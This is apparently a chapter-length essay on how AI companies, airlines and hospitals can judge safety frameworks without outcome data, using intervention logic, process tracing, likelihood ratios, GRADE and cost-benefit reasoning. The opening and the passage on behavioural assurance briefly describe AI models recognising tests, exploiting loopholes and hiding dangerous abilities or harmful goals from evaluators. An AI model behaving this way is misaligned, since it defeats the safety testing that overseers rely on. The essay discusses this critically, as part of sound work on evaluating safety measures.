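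The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives further reasons to be unsure how well the frameworks work. Most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary, and evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Many of the frameworks' safeguards depend on test results, so if a model hides a dangerous ability during testing, a company can follow its framework fully and still release the model without the safeguards it needs. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

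### The case for scoring anyway

Stelling and colleagues give reasons for scoring frameworks that don't depend on a proven link between scores and accidents. They argue that a score shows a company exactly what its framework lacks, and that when one company makes a commitment, it is harder for others to call that commitment impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Regulators and investors can use the scores too, and repeated scoring by the same method can show when a company weakens its commitments.

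The study found gaps that a company can see, and decide to fix, without accident data. Companies scored almost nothing on processes for discovering risks that nobody has thought of yet. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they are willing to accept, and seven scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

The objection is that pressure to raise a score mostly leads companies to improve their wording. A company could quickly copy the best clauses from its peers' frameworks without changing anything else. Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

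California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that copies a strict clause into its framework and then ignores it now takes on some legal risk. But the law also gives companies a reason to write "may" where they would otherwise have written "will", which lowers the framework's score and makes it harder to violate.

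Raters could score a company's follow-through separately from the text of its framework. For each framework, they would list the commitments that came due in the past year, such as publishing a model card or completing an outside review, and report how many the company kept. A company that copied a strong framework but didn't follow it would then score high for its document and low for its conduct.

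## What an intervention logic can support

A company can keep every commitment in its safety framework and be no safer if those commitments do nothing to prevent accidents. People who defend a framework without outcome data usually describe its intervention logic, the chain of steps by which it is supposed to prevent a failure. Once someone writes out the full chain, others can check each step, and most of the checks need neither an accident nor a control group.

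### Writing out the chain

An airline might require mechanics to report worn parts. For the rule to prevent an accident, a mechanic has to notice the wear and report it, a manager has to decide to replace the part, and staff have to fit the new one before the old one fails. Suppose 100 worn parts would each cause an accident if nobody acted.

| Step | Chance that it happens, given the steps before it | Dangerous parts that get this far |
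|---|---|---|
| A mechanic notices the wear | 0.9 | 90 |
| The mechanic reports it | 0.8 | 72 |
| A manager decides to replace the part | 0.5 | 36 |
| Staff replace it in time | 0.9 | 32 |

If a new part always removes the danger, the rule prevents

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32

or 32% of the accidents, even though three of the four steps work at least 80% of the time. The managers' decision matters most. If mechanics noticed every worn part, the figure would rise only to 36%. If managers acted on every report, it would rise to 65%. With managers as they are, perfecting all the other steps would still leave half of the accidents.

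Each step's probability has to apply to the dangerous parts that reach that step. Managers may act on half of all reports, but if most reports concern torn seats and broken reading lights, the rate for worn engine parts could be much higher or lower. Writing out the chain can also reveal a missing step. If a framework tells staff how to report hazards but names nobody who must act on the reports, the managers' decision is missing.

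Most frameworks have more than one safeguard, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in 100. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a faulty gauge that both rely on, disables both 5% of the time. Each still fails one time in ten overall, so its chance p of failing when the gauge works must satisfy

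0.05 + 0.95p = 0.10

which gives p ≈ 0.053. The chance that both fail is then

0.05 + 0.95p² ≈ 0.053

or about one in 19. The two safeguards together are five times less reliable than the independent calculation suggests, although the record of either one alone would look the same. A third safeguard that used the same gauge would improve the odds only to about one in 20, while halving the gauge's failures would improve them to one in 36. AI companies face this problem when several of their safeguards start from the same test results.

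### Checking a measure before using it

Patient safety researchers draw a longer chain, from the organisation to the patient. It begins with factors that a hospital's managers cannot fully control, such as national directives, buildings and budgets. Next come management processes such as training, then what staff do at the bedside, and finally what happens to patients. A measure aimed at management usually reaches patients through something in between, such as morale or sickness absence. When senior managers tour the wards, for instance, much has to happen before any patient benefits. A connector that prevents an anaesthetic tube from being attached in the wrong place works directly at the bedside, without first having to improve morale.

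The same researchers recommend a pre-implementation evaluation, which means checking a measure before anyone puts it into practice. It has four stages:

1. Establish that there is a problem, from incident reports, audits or staff experience.
2. Study how people work now, at every level of the chain.
3. Design the measure, and describe it in enough detail for others to copy.
4. Work through what could follow, including harm, by discussion, calculation or rehearsal.

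Suppose a hospital suspects that poor teamwork endangers patients on its labour ward. Observers might find that doctors and midwives are unsure who does what, which would give the hospital a reason to design training around roles. Before starting, it would ask staff what might go wrong, and they might say that the training timetable would take midwives off the ward when patients need them. The hospital could then change the timetable and go through the stages again.

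Safety measures can backfire in ways few people would guess. Some hospitals put alcohol-based hand rub on their wards, and alcoholic patients stole and drank it. An evaluation on paper can catch only the side effects somebody thinks of, so it reduces the risk of backfiring but doesn't remove it. It also lets the hospital record conditions before the measure starts, which nobody can do afterwards.

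### Looking for traces

Once a framework is in use, its steps leave evidence. Political scientists developed process tracing to judge from such evidence whether one event led to another. Suppose the airline replaced a worn part. Its managers credit the reporting rule, while a sceptic thinks the part was due for replacement anyway.

An investigator might first look for a report from before the replacement. This is a hoop test, one that a claim must pass to remain plausible. The lack of a report would seriously weaken the managers' claim, but finding one would support it only slightly, because mechanics also report parts that the airline is about to replace on schedule. A work order that gives the report as the reason for the replacement would be a smoking gun, evidence that is very unlikely to exist unless the claim is true. Its absence would weaken the claim only slightly, since busy staff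 often leave the reason blank. Likelihood ratios express the difference between the two tests, here with invented probabilities.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the rule led to the replacement | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report (hoop test) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Work order citing the report (smoking gun) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.7 |

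Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance would raise it to 66% on finding the report and lower it to 9% on finding none. Finding the work order would instead raise it from 50% to 97%, and finding none would lower it to 41%. An investigator who finds both should use a combined likelihood ratio of 30 rather than multiply the report's 1.9 by the work order's 30, because a work order can cite a report only if the report exists.

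That is far stronger than the likelihood ratio of 1.2 from three clean years at twelve AI companies, but it supports a much smaller claim. The work order shows that the rule led to one replacement. An engineer would have to examine the old part to judge whether it was about to fail.

The probabilities are judgements, so the investigator should write them down before opening the files, preferably with the sceptic's agreement. If the safety department picks its ten best examples, tracing them will show that the rule sometimes works. To learn how often it works, the investigator has to draw reports at random and follow each one to its end. This also gives an estimate of the managers' probability, which was put at 0.5.

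### What observers saw in English intensive care units

Files show what staff wrote down, which may differ from what they did. Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed staff at work during Matching Michigan, the English programme in which infections fell equally fast in the units still waiting to join. They spent about 910 hours in 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 staff.

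The programme wanted staff to go through a checklist while a doctor inserted a central line, to catch any missed step. Only eight of the 17 units understood this. Others treated the checklist as a form to fill in afterwards, and only two units consistently used it as intended. Only three units handed out the staff survey meant to start a discussion of safety, and three displayed their infection rates where staff could see them. One unit's safety team met only by email. The programme therefore had low fidelity, meaning that people did not carry it out as designed.

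If the checklist had caused the national fall in infections, most units would have been using it during insertions. Most were not, so the claim fails this hoop test. An auditor who read only the paperwork could easily have missed this, because a unit that fills in its checklists afterwards still has a full set on file.

Yet the practices on the checklist were widespread. Staff routinely cleaned patients' skin with chlorhexidine and were good at washing their hands, including in the two units outside the programme. Most staff described years of gradual improvement under many influences. The last step in the intervention logic happened without the earlier ones because other influences had led staff to the same good practice.

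Observation also showed why a checklist may not be enough. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because the consultant in charge did it that way. In the unit that changed most, a consultant had senior nurses watch each insertion, including his own and those of the other consultants, and encouraged them to interrupt.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues classed one unit as transformed by the programme, five as boosted and 11 as little affected. These numbers do not measure the programme's effect, because the researchers sorted the units mainly by how far staff credited it with their practices, and staff cannot observe what they would have done without it. The visits were also snapshots, without a systematic audit, and the researchers could not verify infection rates. One of the researchers, Bion, was the programme's clinical lead, though the findings were not favourable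 to it.

England copied most of the components of the original Michigan project. One theory is that Michigan succeeded because its units formed a community that met often and came to expect improvement from one another. English units did not meet again after their training sessions, and the organisers gave up on teleconferences because few people joined. If the theory is right, England left out much of what made those components work. But nobody observed the Michigan units for this at the time, so the theory is a reconstruction.

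### Contribution and circumstances

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, developed contribution analysis for programmes like this one, where many influences contribute to the same result. An evaluator writes out the chain and its assumptions, gathers evidence on each step, drafts an account of what the programme contributed, and looks for more evidence where that account is weakest. A claim of contribution is reasonable if the chain is plausible, people carried out the activities, the expected results followed, and the evaluator has allowed for other influences.

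Matching Michigan meets these conditions only in part. The recommended practices were well supported, and infections fell. But most units did little of the programme beyond counting infections, and national policy had promoted the same practices for years. A fair conclusion is that the programme contributed in a few units and was probably not the main cause of the national fall. The method's weak point is that the search for other influences has no natural end, so an evaluator who hopes for a favourable answer can stop looking early.

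Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley's realist evaluation starts from the idea that a programme only gives people reasons or resources, and that their circumstances affect how they respond. The evaluator asks what works for whom and in what circumstances, instead of whether a programme works. Infection counts in the English units are a good example.

| What the count showed | Circumstances | Response |
|---|---|---|
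| High rate | Staff trusted the data and had a committed leader | Shocked staff changed their practice |
| High rate | Staff thought the data were poor | They dismissed the figure |
| Low rate | Staff trusted the data and wanted to improve further | They used it to reinforce good practice |
| Low rate | Staff thought they had already solved the problem | They saw no need to change, though the data were sometimes unreliable |

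An average effect of counting infections would hide all four responses. A hospital considering the programme could learn more from the table, which suggests making sure that senior doctors trust the data before anyone publishes a rate. But researchers found these patterns after the fact, in 17 units that differed in so many ways that some explanation would always fit. To test the patterns properly, researchers would need to predict which new units will respond and then check whether they do.

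### Whether a mechanism counts as evidence

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much weight evidence of a mechanism deserves. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) defends the current version of this Russo–Williamson thesis.

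The argument is that evidence of a mechanism and evidence of a correlation each make up for the other's weakness. Confounding, bias or luck can produce a correlation, and a well-supported mechanism makes those explanations less likely. A mechanism can be real but have no overall effect because something else counteracts it, and a correlation shows the net result. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* (Auker-Howlett and Wilde, 2019) compares this to reinforced concrete, in which the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension.

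Auker-Howlett and Wilde give the example of a treatment for hepatitis C. The drug interferon leaves the body so quickly that patients taking three doses a week still spend two days without a useful amount of it, while the virus multiplies rapidly. Attaching a polymer makes the drug last longer. They argue that this knowledge was part of the evidence for switching to the modified drug.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer takes much the same approach to deciding whether a substance causes cancer. Separate groups of experts review studies of people, studies of animals and studies of mechanisms, then meet to reach an overall classification.

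One argument against relying on mechanisms is that they have misled doctors before. Doctors once used them to justify bloodletting, and a persuasive mechanism supported the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but killed patients. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give several reasons for such failures. People rarely know all the mechanisms that a treatment sets off, and the ones they know may behave differently outside the laboratory. In laboratory tests, for instance, the herbal remedy St John's wort speeds up enzymes that break down many steroids, but in a clinical study it did not lower the levels of the steroids measured. Some treatments can also do the opposite of what doctors intend, as when an epilepsy drug causes seizures.

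Howick and colleagues also describe a nutrition programme that failed when it was tried in another country. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, food supplements, health care and advice for mothers coincided with a fall of at least a third in severe malnutrition among children aged six months to two years. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The food often went to other family members. Men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and in many households the mother-in-law, whom the project had not targeted, made decisions about food.

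Planners could have looked for these differences in advance, but they would have faced the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism will work in a new place, we have to know how it behaves there, and if we know that, we hardly need the study from the old place. The problem may be less serious than it sounds, because checking who buys the food is much easier than repeating the whole study. An AI company that copies an airline's reporting system could similarly check whether its reports reach anyone with the power to stop a release.

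Critics also worry that evidence about mechanisms gives interested parties more room to argue. A rule such as "approve the drug after two positive trials" leaves less to judgement than a debate about biology. Jones and colleagues reply that researchers can grade studies of mechanisms for bias, as they do trials, and can check one kind of study against the other because their biases differ. This is a good reply where both kinds exist. But there is almost no comparative evidence for frameworks against rare catastrophes, so even under the Russo–Williamson thesis a good mechanism would not be enough.

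In *Exposing the Vanities-and a Qualified Defense-of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick argues that a mechanism is unnecessary when good controlled studies exist, but he defends reasoning from mechanisms where people can overcome its problems.

Finding a broken link in a causal chain can be more informative than finding the chain intact. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* recommends scepticism when strong evidence for a drug's mechanism comes with weak evidence from patients. When weak evidence from patients favours a drug but strong evidence counts against its mechanism, the apparent benefit is probably spurious. Similarly, if a factory's injuries fall after it adopts a framework that nobody follows, the framework is unlikely to be the reason.

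Knowing the mechanism can also help explain why a trial found no difference. *Mechanisms Matter* (Ratnayake, 2026) examines trials that compared surgical masks with respirators, which filter better and fit more closely. Two of the trials, one in hospitals and one at outpatient sites, found no significant difference, but healthcare workers in both groups wore their masks or respirators mainly when close to patients with respiratory symptoms. If the viruses also spread further through the air, workers in both groups could have caught them while wearing neither. In a Beijing trial, 7.2% of staff assigned to wear respirators for the entire shift developed a respiratory illness, compared with 17.1% of those in surgical masks.

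That supports Ratnayake's reading, but the Beijing trial found no significant difference in laboratory-confirmed viral infections, which are closer to the proposed mechanism. Researchers could also use the same reasoning to explain away any disappointing trial. They can guard against this by stating in advance how the measure should work and when people must use it.

### A sensible measure that raised hospital admissions

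Many older people take several drugs, misunderstand some of them and suffer side effects. Sending a pharmacist to their homes should help, and British health policy recommended regular medication reviews. Holland, Lenaghan and colleagues (2005), in *Does home based medication review keep older people out of hospital?*, report a randomised trial of the idea called HOMER. (This is Richard Holland, a public health researcher, not the statistician who named the fundamental problem of causal inference.)

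The HOMER trial recruited 872 patients aged 80 or over who were going home after an emergency stay in hospital. Half received usual care. The others were to get two visits from a pharmacist, who would explain their drugs, remove old ones and tell their doctor about possible reactions. An Australian trial of a similar service had cut admissions by 25%, and HOMER was large enough to detect a cut of 20%.

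| Over six months | Pharmacist visits | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency readmissions | 234 | 178 |
| Deaths | 49 | 63 |

The rate of readmission was 30% higher with the visits (95% range 7% to 58%). The range may be too narrow, because the analysis treated readmissions as independent events, when one frail patient can return to hospital several times. Deaths were less frequent with the visits, but the difference could easily have been chance.

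The early steps of the chain seem to have worked. Holland, Lenaghan and colleagues (2006), in *Delivering a home-based medication review*, found that the share of visited patients who hoarded unnecessary drugs fell from 40% to 19% by the second visit. Somebody acted on at least 35% of the pharmacists' recommendations. The pharmacists themselves thought that nearly three-quarters of their visits had definitely or probably been useful. (The hoarding figures have no control group, and the pharmacists who gave the advice also recorded the results.)

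The researchers did not measure the intermediate steps: whether patients understood their drugs better, took them more reliably or had fewer reactions. They could therefore only suggest explanations for the extra admissions. Patients may have learned to recognise warning signs and sought help sooner, which would be a benefit. They may have started taking all their drugs, an average of about six a day, and suffered side effects they had avoided by skipping doses. Or the visits may have made them more anxious and more dependent on health services. A hospital would want to expand the service in the first case and change it in the other two, but it cannot tell from the admissions alone which case applies.

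A simple calculation beforehand might have lowered expectations. Adverse drug reactions were related to about 6.5% of hospital admissions in Britain, so preventing all of them would have cut admissions by about that much. The share is higher among older people, and patients who take their drugs more reliably might avoid other admissions too, but a 20% cut was still a lot to expect from two visits.

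HOMER shows that competent people can carry out a plausible measure, see its first steps succeed, believe that it is helping, and be wrong about the outcome that matters. It does not prove that all medication reviews are harmful. Of three other large British trials, two found fewer admissions and one found more, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### When a mechanism deserves confidence

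Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2010), in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning*, accept a mechanism as evidence if the causal chain from intervention to outcome has no important gaps and the reasoning allows for complexity. For safety frameworks, this standard favours measures with a short chain, tested steps and known side effects.

The anaesthetic connector is a good example. Its chain has essentially one step, because a tube that does not fit cannot deliver the wrong gas. Engineers can test that step repeatedly in a workshop and list the likely side effects, such as a delay when staff cannot find the right connector in an emergency. Evidence from workplace injuries is consistent with this, since engineering controls did best in the review by Dyreborg and colleagues.

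A longer chain can also deserve confidence if people can observe the uncertain step in the case at hand. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those with a burst one. Doctors can use a scan to find out which kind a patient has, so they do not have to assume that the patient resembles the average trial participant.

Most safety frameworks depend on longer causal chains that include human decisions, which makes them harder to test. An airline could plant 20 harmless but serious-looking reports and count how many its managers act on. If they act on 18, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 68% to 99%. But this result only describes how managers behave when acting requires fairly little sacrifice, and some may guess that it is a drill. An AI company can test in an afternoon whether its monitoring system detects a planted breach, but it cannot easily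 test whether its executives would cancel a profitable release.

### From a working chain to a better framework

A sound intervention logic shows that a framework could prevent failures. If investigators also observe the steps happening and find evidence connecting them, they can reasonably conclude that the framework contributed to particular results, though they still cannot tell from this how large its effect was.

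Part of the problem is that small errors multiply. The airline's rule prevents 32% of accidents if the four probabilities are right. If each is 0.1 too high, the true figure is 18%, and if each is 0.1 too low, it is 54%. Few organisations know to within ten percentage points how often their managers would act on a serious warning.

Even exact probabilities would not be enough to rank two safety rules, because other people may prevent the same accidents in other ways, as English nurses and doctors did with infections. Suppose that pilots' own checks would have caught 20 of the 32 dangerous parts that the reporting rule catches. The rule then prevents 12 accidents. A rival rule might catch only 25 dangerous parts, but mostly in places that pilots cannot see, so that their checks would have caught just five. It prevents 20 accidents and is the better rule, although it catches fewer parts. Investigators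 could find conclusive evidence that the rules led to every one of these replacements and still rank the rules wrongly by counting them.

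## Deciding when outcome evidence is missing

An airline that puts off choosing between two safety frameworks still has to fly under some set of rules. Companies and regulators therefore decide on the evidence they have, which is usually a mixture of an audit score, a plausible causal chain, a paper test on past accidents, and perhaps a few years without a disaster. They have to judge how strong this evidence is and whether it is enough to act on.

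### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a regulator gives a framework one chance in five of reducing failures, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Three independent reviews, each twice as probable if the framework works as if it does not, give

(1/4) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2/1

The probability has risen from 20% to 67%, although no single review was worth much.

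Independence here means that, once we know whether the framework works, the result of one review tells us nothing about the others. If the second and third reviewers simply restate the judgement of the first, their reviews would have been favourable either way. Their likelihood ratios are 1, and the odds reach only

(1/4) × 2 × 1 × 1 = 1/2

or a probability of 33%.

Most real evidence is somewhere in between. Suppose a reviewer who judges independently has a 60% chance of approving a framework that works and a 30% chance of approving one that doesn't. The first reviewer approves. If each later reviewer copies that verdict half the time, a further approval has a likelihood ratio of

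(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.80/0.65 ≈ 1.23

| How often the later reviewers copy the first | Combined ratio for three approvals | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 67% |
| Half the time | 3.0 | 43% |
| Always | 2 | 33% |

The multiplication has to include unfavourable evidence too. If the regulator saw three independent approvals but the framework's designers had withheld two independent rejections, the combined ratio for all five would be 2.6 instead of 8, and the probability would be 40%.

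All the ratios also have to concern the same claim. High agreement between raters may be strong evidence that people can apply a framework consistently, but its ratio for the claim that the framework prevents accidents is close to 1.

Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026) are unusually candid about dependent evidence in *AspisAI*. The AspisAI program checks whether an organisation complies with several cyber security and privacy standards at once. It turns 26 requirements from four standards into rules. One rule, for example, is that at least 90% of accounts must use a second login step. In a test on an invented electricity company, the program gave the expected answer in all 11 cases and found all three gaps its designers had planted.

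But the paper acknowledges that the "rules, evidence, and ground truth share one author". If that person had misread a standard, all three could contain the same mistake and the program would still score 11 out of 11. The score shows that the program does what its designer intended, but gives almost no evidence about whether the designer understood the standards.

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues therefore give more weight to two outside checks. They compared seven of their links between standards with links published by NIST, the US standards agency, and four matched exactly. The other three pointed to related controls, which the researchers do not count as errors. With only seven links, the 95% interval for exact agreement runs from about 18% to 90%. They also ran AspisAI on data from OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that rates the security of open-source software. For the Prometheus project, AspisAI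 marked eight of ten controls as passed and found two gaps, unfixed vulnerabilities and unsigned releases. Scorecard has its own checks for both problems, so AspisAI may partly be repeating Scorecard's findings.

The most useful test was an attempt to break the program. It showed that the program accepted evidence that an organisation had declared but not proved, a fault that the 11 perfect answers had not exposed.

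Running more tests of the same kind can also add nothing. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that an AI model that hides a harmful goal during testing produces the same results as a model without one. If it hides the goal perfectly, a clean test has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do a thousand clean tests combined. They recommend adding evidence from inside the model. In one experiment they cite, a detector that reads a model's internal activity caught at least 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, the detector is about 20 times more likely to leave an honest response unflagged than a deceptive one. However, outside inspectors usually lack the access to run such a detector, and it might do worse on kinds of deception it hasn't been tested on.

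### Bradford Hill's considerations and GRADE

Likelihood ratios need numbers that people often have to guess. Medicine also has more informal ways of weighing evidence without a trial. In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. They include whether the exposure came before the outcome, how strong the association is, whether different studies agree, whether more of the supposed cause goes with a larger effect, and whether there is a plausible mechanism.

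Hill did not mean people to count how many of his considerations a causal claim satisfies. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) show why in *When are randomised trials unnecessary*, using a trick for removing a bead from a child's nose in which the mother closes the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. They judged the trick on seven of Hill's considerations, and it met only three: the blow came before the bead moved, the effect was very strong and the mechanism was plausible. Yet it worked for 15 of the 19 children in the only published series, and they think that is enough to recommend it without a trial.

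For safety frameworks, Hill's considerations are most useful as predictions to check. If a hospital programme reduces infections, the infections it targets should fall most where staff carry it out most fully, and other infections should fall less. In Matching Michigan, the untargeted infections fell in parallel, which counts against the programme as the main cause. A stronger effect with fuller adoption can still mislead, because well-run hospitals may both follow programmes closely and be safer for other reasons. Agreement between studies can also mislead, because ten before-and-after studies made during the same long-term trend are not independent evidence.

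Many panels that write medical guidelines use GRADE to turn such judgements into a rating of how confident people should be in an estimated effect: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. A panel lowers the rating if the studies are open to bias or measured something other than the outcome of interest, if their results conflict or their estimates are imprecise, or if unfavourable studies seem to have gone unpublished.

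A panel can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for any of three reasons:

- The effect is large, usually at least a doubling or halving of the risk. A fivefold effect can raise the rating by two levels.
- A larger dose has a larger effect.
- The likely confounding would have hidden the effect. If the most dangerous hospitals adopt a framework and end up safer than the others, their original danger cannot explain the result.

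For example, in the 2009 study of the surgical checklist, deaths fell by slightly less than half, and the results varied considerably between countries. Based on that study alone, the evidence on deaths would be rated low or worse. The evidence for AI companies' frameworks would be rated very low, because it consists mostly of scores for documents and there have been too few catastrophes for a precise estimate. A very low rating means that the true effect could be much larger or smaller than any estimate, not that the effect is small.

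GRADE keeps this rating separate from the recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if, for instance, patients will probably die without it and it does little harm.

### The parachute argument

People who think a safety measure is too obviously useful to need a trial often mention parachutes, as Thomas did in the review of safety management systems. The comparison comes from a satirical paper by Smith and Pell (2003), *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They searched the medical literature for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine should take part in one.

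Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues then carried out the trial, reported in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018). They approached 92 people on aircraft, and 23 agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The people who did not take part were flying at an average of about 9,100 metres. The participants jumped from parked aircraft, from an average of 0.6 metres, so nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury.

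The trial was properly randomised, but no one who needed a parachute took part. A trial that randomly assigned companies to a strict or a lax AI safety framework could fail in the same way. Companies with the most dangerous models might refuse to join because they could be assigned the lax framework, and the rest might do equally well under either. The trial of frameworks would then show no difference, even if the strict one would have prevented disasters at the companies that refused.

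Yeh and colleagues also calculated how many people a trial at normal skydiving height would need. They assumed that 99% of people without a parachute would die or be badly hurt and that parachutes would prevent 95% of these deaths and injuries. A trial with 14 jumpers would then have a 99% chance of detecting the difference.

Glasziou and colleagues suggest a rule for when an effect is large enough to do without a trial. The result should have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, and the rate of improvement with the treatment should be more than ten times the rate without it. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, and came out within ten seconds of the mother's blow, the ratio is

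1 / (0.5/720) = 1,440

where 0.5 stands in for the zero times that the bead came out by itself. Confounding rarely produces a ratio above ten. It can easily produce a ratio of about two, and the evidence that misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene was of that size. A framework that halves failures also has a ratio of two, so even if failures were common enough to count, its supporters could not claim the exemption.

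Doctors' own use of the comparison is another reason for caution. By early 2016, medical papers had likened at least 35 practices to parachutes. Researchers had nevertheless planned, started or finished trials of 22 of them. The trials found a clear benefit for six practices and rejected five. For the rest, the trials had mixed results, stopped early or were still under way.

Some parts of a framework may obviously work without a trial to prove it. For example, an AI agent with no network connection cannot use one to break into another company's computers. But knowing that a measure works doesn't tell us whether it works better than the alternatives. Glasziou and colleagues think that one operation for severe heartburn obviously works, but that doctors still need randomised trials to find out whether it works better than drugs or other operations.

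### When to adopt an unproven framework

Whether to adopt a framework depends on its cost, its side effects and the harm of doing without it, as well as on the probability that it works. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost $2 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. Framework A costs $3 million a year. On the available evidence, it has a 40% chance of halving the risk and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected saving is

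0.4 × 0.5 × $20 million = $4 million

which is more than the framework costs. Adopting it is reasonable even though it probably does nothing.

The decision would reverse if the framework cost $6 million instead of $3 million, or if its extra approvals delayed urgent security fixes and added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk whether or not the rest of the framework worked.

| $ million a year | No framework | Framework A | A at twice the cost | A with delayed fixes |
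|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from catastrophes | 20 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Cost of the framework | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 19 | 22 | 21 |

The 40% is a guess, so the company should also work out how low the probability could be before the decision changed. At the original cost, framework A is worth adopting if its chance of halving the risk is above 30%. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 30%.

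A good reason to adopt a framework is not evidence that it produces better outcomes than another. A rival framework that costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of halving the risk would also bring the total to $19 million. The company could reasonably choose either, and its choice would not show that the one it chose prevents more failures.

Waiting has a cost as well, and whether it is worth paying depends on what the company will learn and whether it can change its mind. Suppose that after one year a study will reveal for certain whether framework A works. The company would then use it only if it does, which is worth an average of 0.4 × ($10 million − $3 million), or $2.8 million a year. Over ten years the expected gains are:

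| Choice | Expected gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now and drop A if it fails the study | $26.2 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | $25.2 million |
| Adopt now with no way to drop A for ten years | $10 million |

The company should adopt the framework now if it can drop it later, but wait for the study if adopting means a ten-year commitment. For rare catastrophes, though, such a study is unlikely to be available within ten years, so the company would give up $1 million a year by waiting and learn nothing.

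If a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, a framework's $3 million cost hardly matters compared with whether the framework lowers the overall risk, once its side effects are included. Even a small increase in risk from delayed fixes would add $200 million a year in expected losses. Neither the severity of a catastrophe nor the existence of side effects is therefore enough to decide whether a framework is justified.

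The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If the company would pay only a quarter of the original $2 billion and the public would suffer the rest, the company's expected saving from framework A is $1 million a year, so it would not spend $3 million on the framework, even though adopting it is worthwhile for society as a whole. This is an argument for regulation, but regulators have no better outcome evidence than the company does.

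### How much evidence AI policy needs

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. If they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend any particular policy.

Some researchers and politicians put more weight on the danger of acting too early. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. In an essay that year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. One reason is that a rule aimed at a danger that AI barely increases can be costly and protect nobody. Supporters of this view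 therefore want to know the marginal risk, which is how much danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They also favour measures that are useful whatever AI turns out to do, such as fixing insecure software.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can become a reason for delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while their products continued to cause harm. They also argue that the evidence on AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and employ or fund many of the researchers, and because some harms are much easier to measure than others. Past safety may also be weak evidence about the risk of an unprecedented disaster. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

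Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register powerful models, report incidents or have outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including protection for whistleblowers and public reports on how companies monitor their models after release.

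The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can abuse calls for evidence, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. By the mid-1960s, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, so the companies were disputing existing evidence. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. Damage to the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer parallel because scientists predicted it before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

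S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, overstated the problem when he wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". That demand led to the trial which showed that the drugs for extra heartbeats were killing patients.

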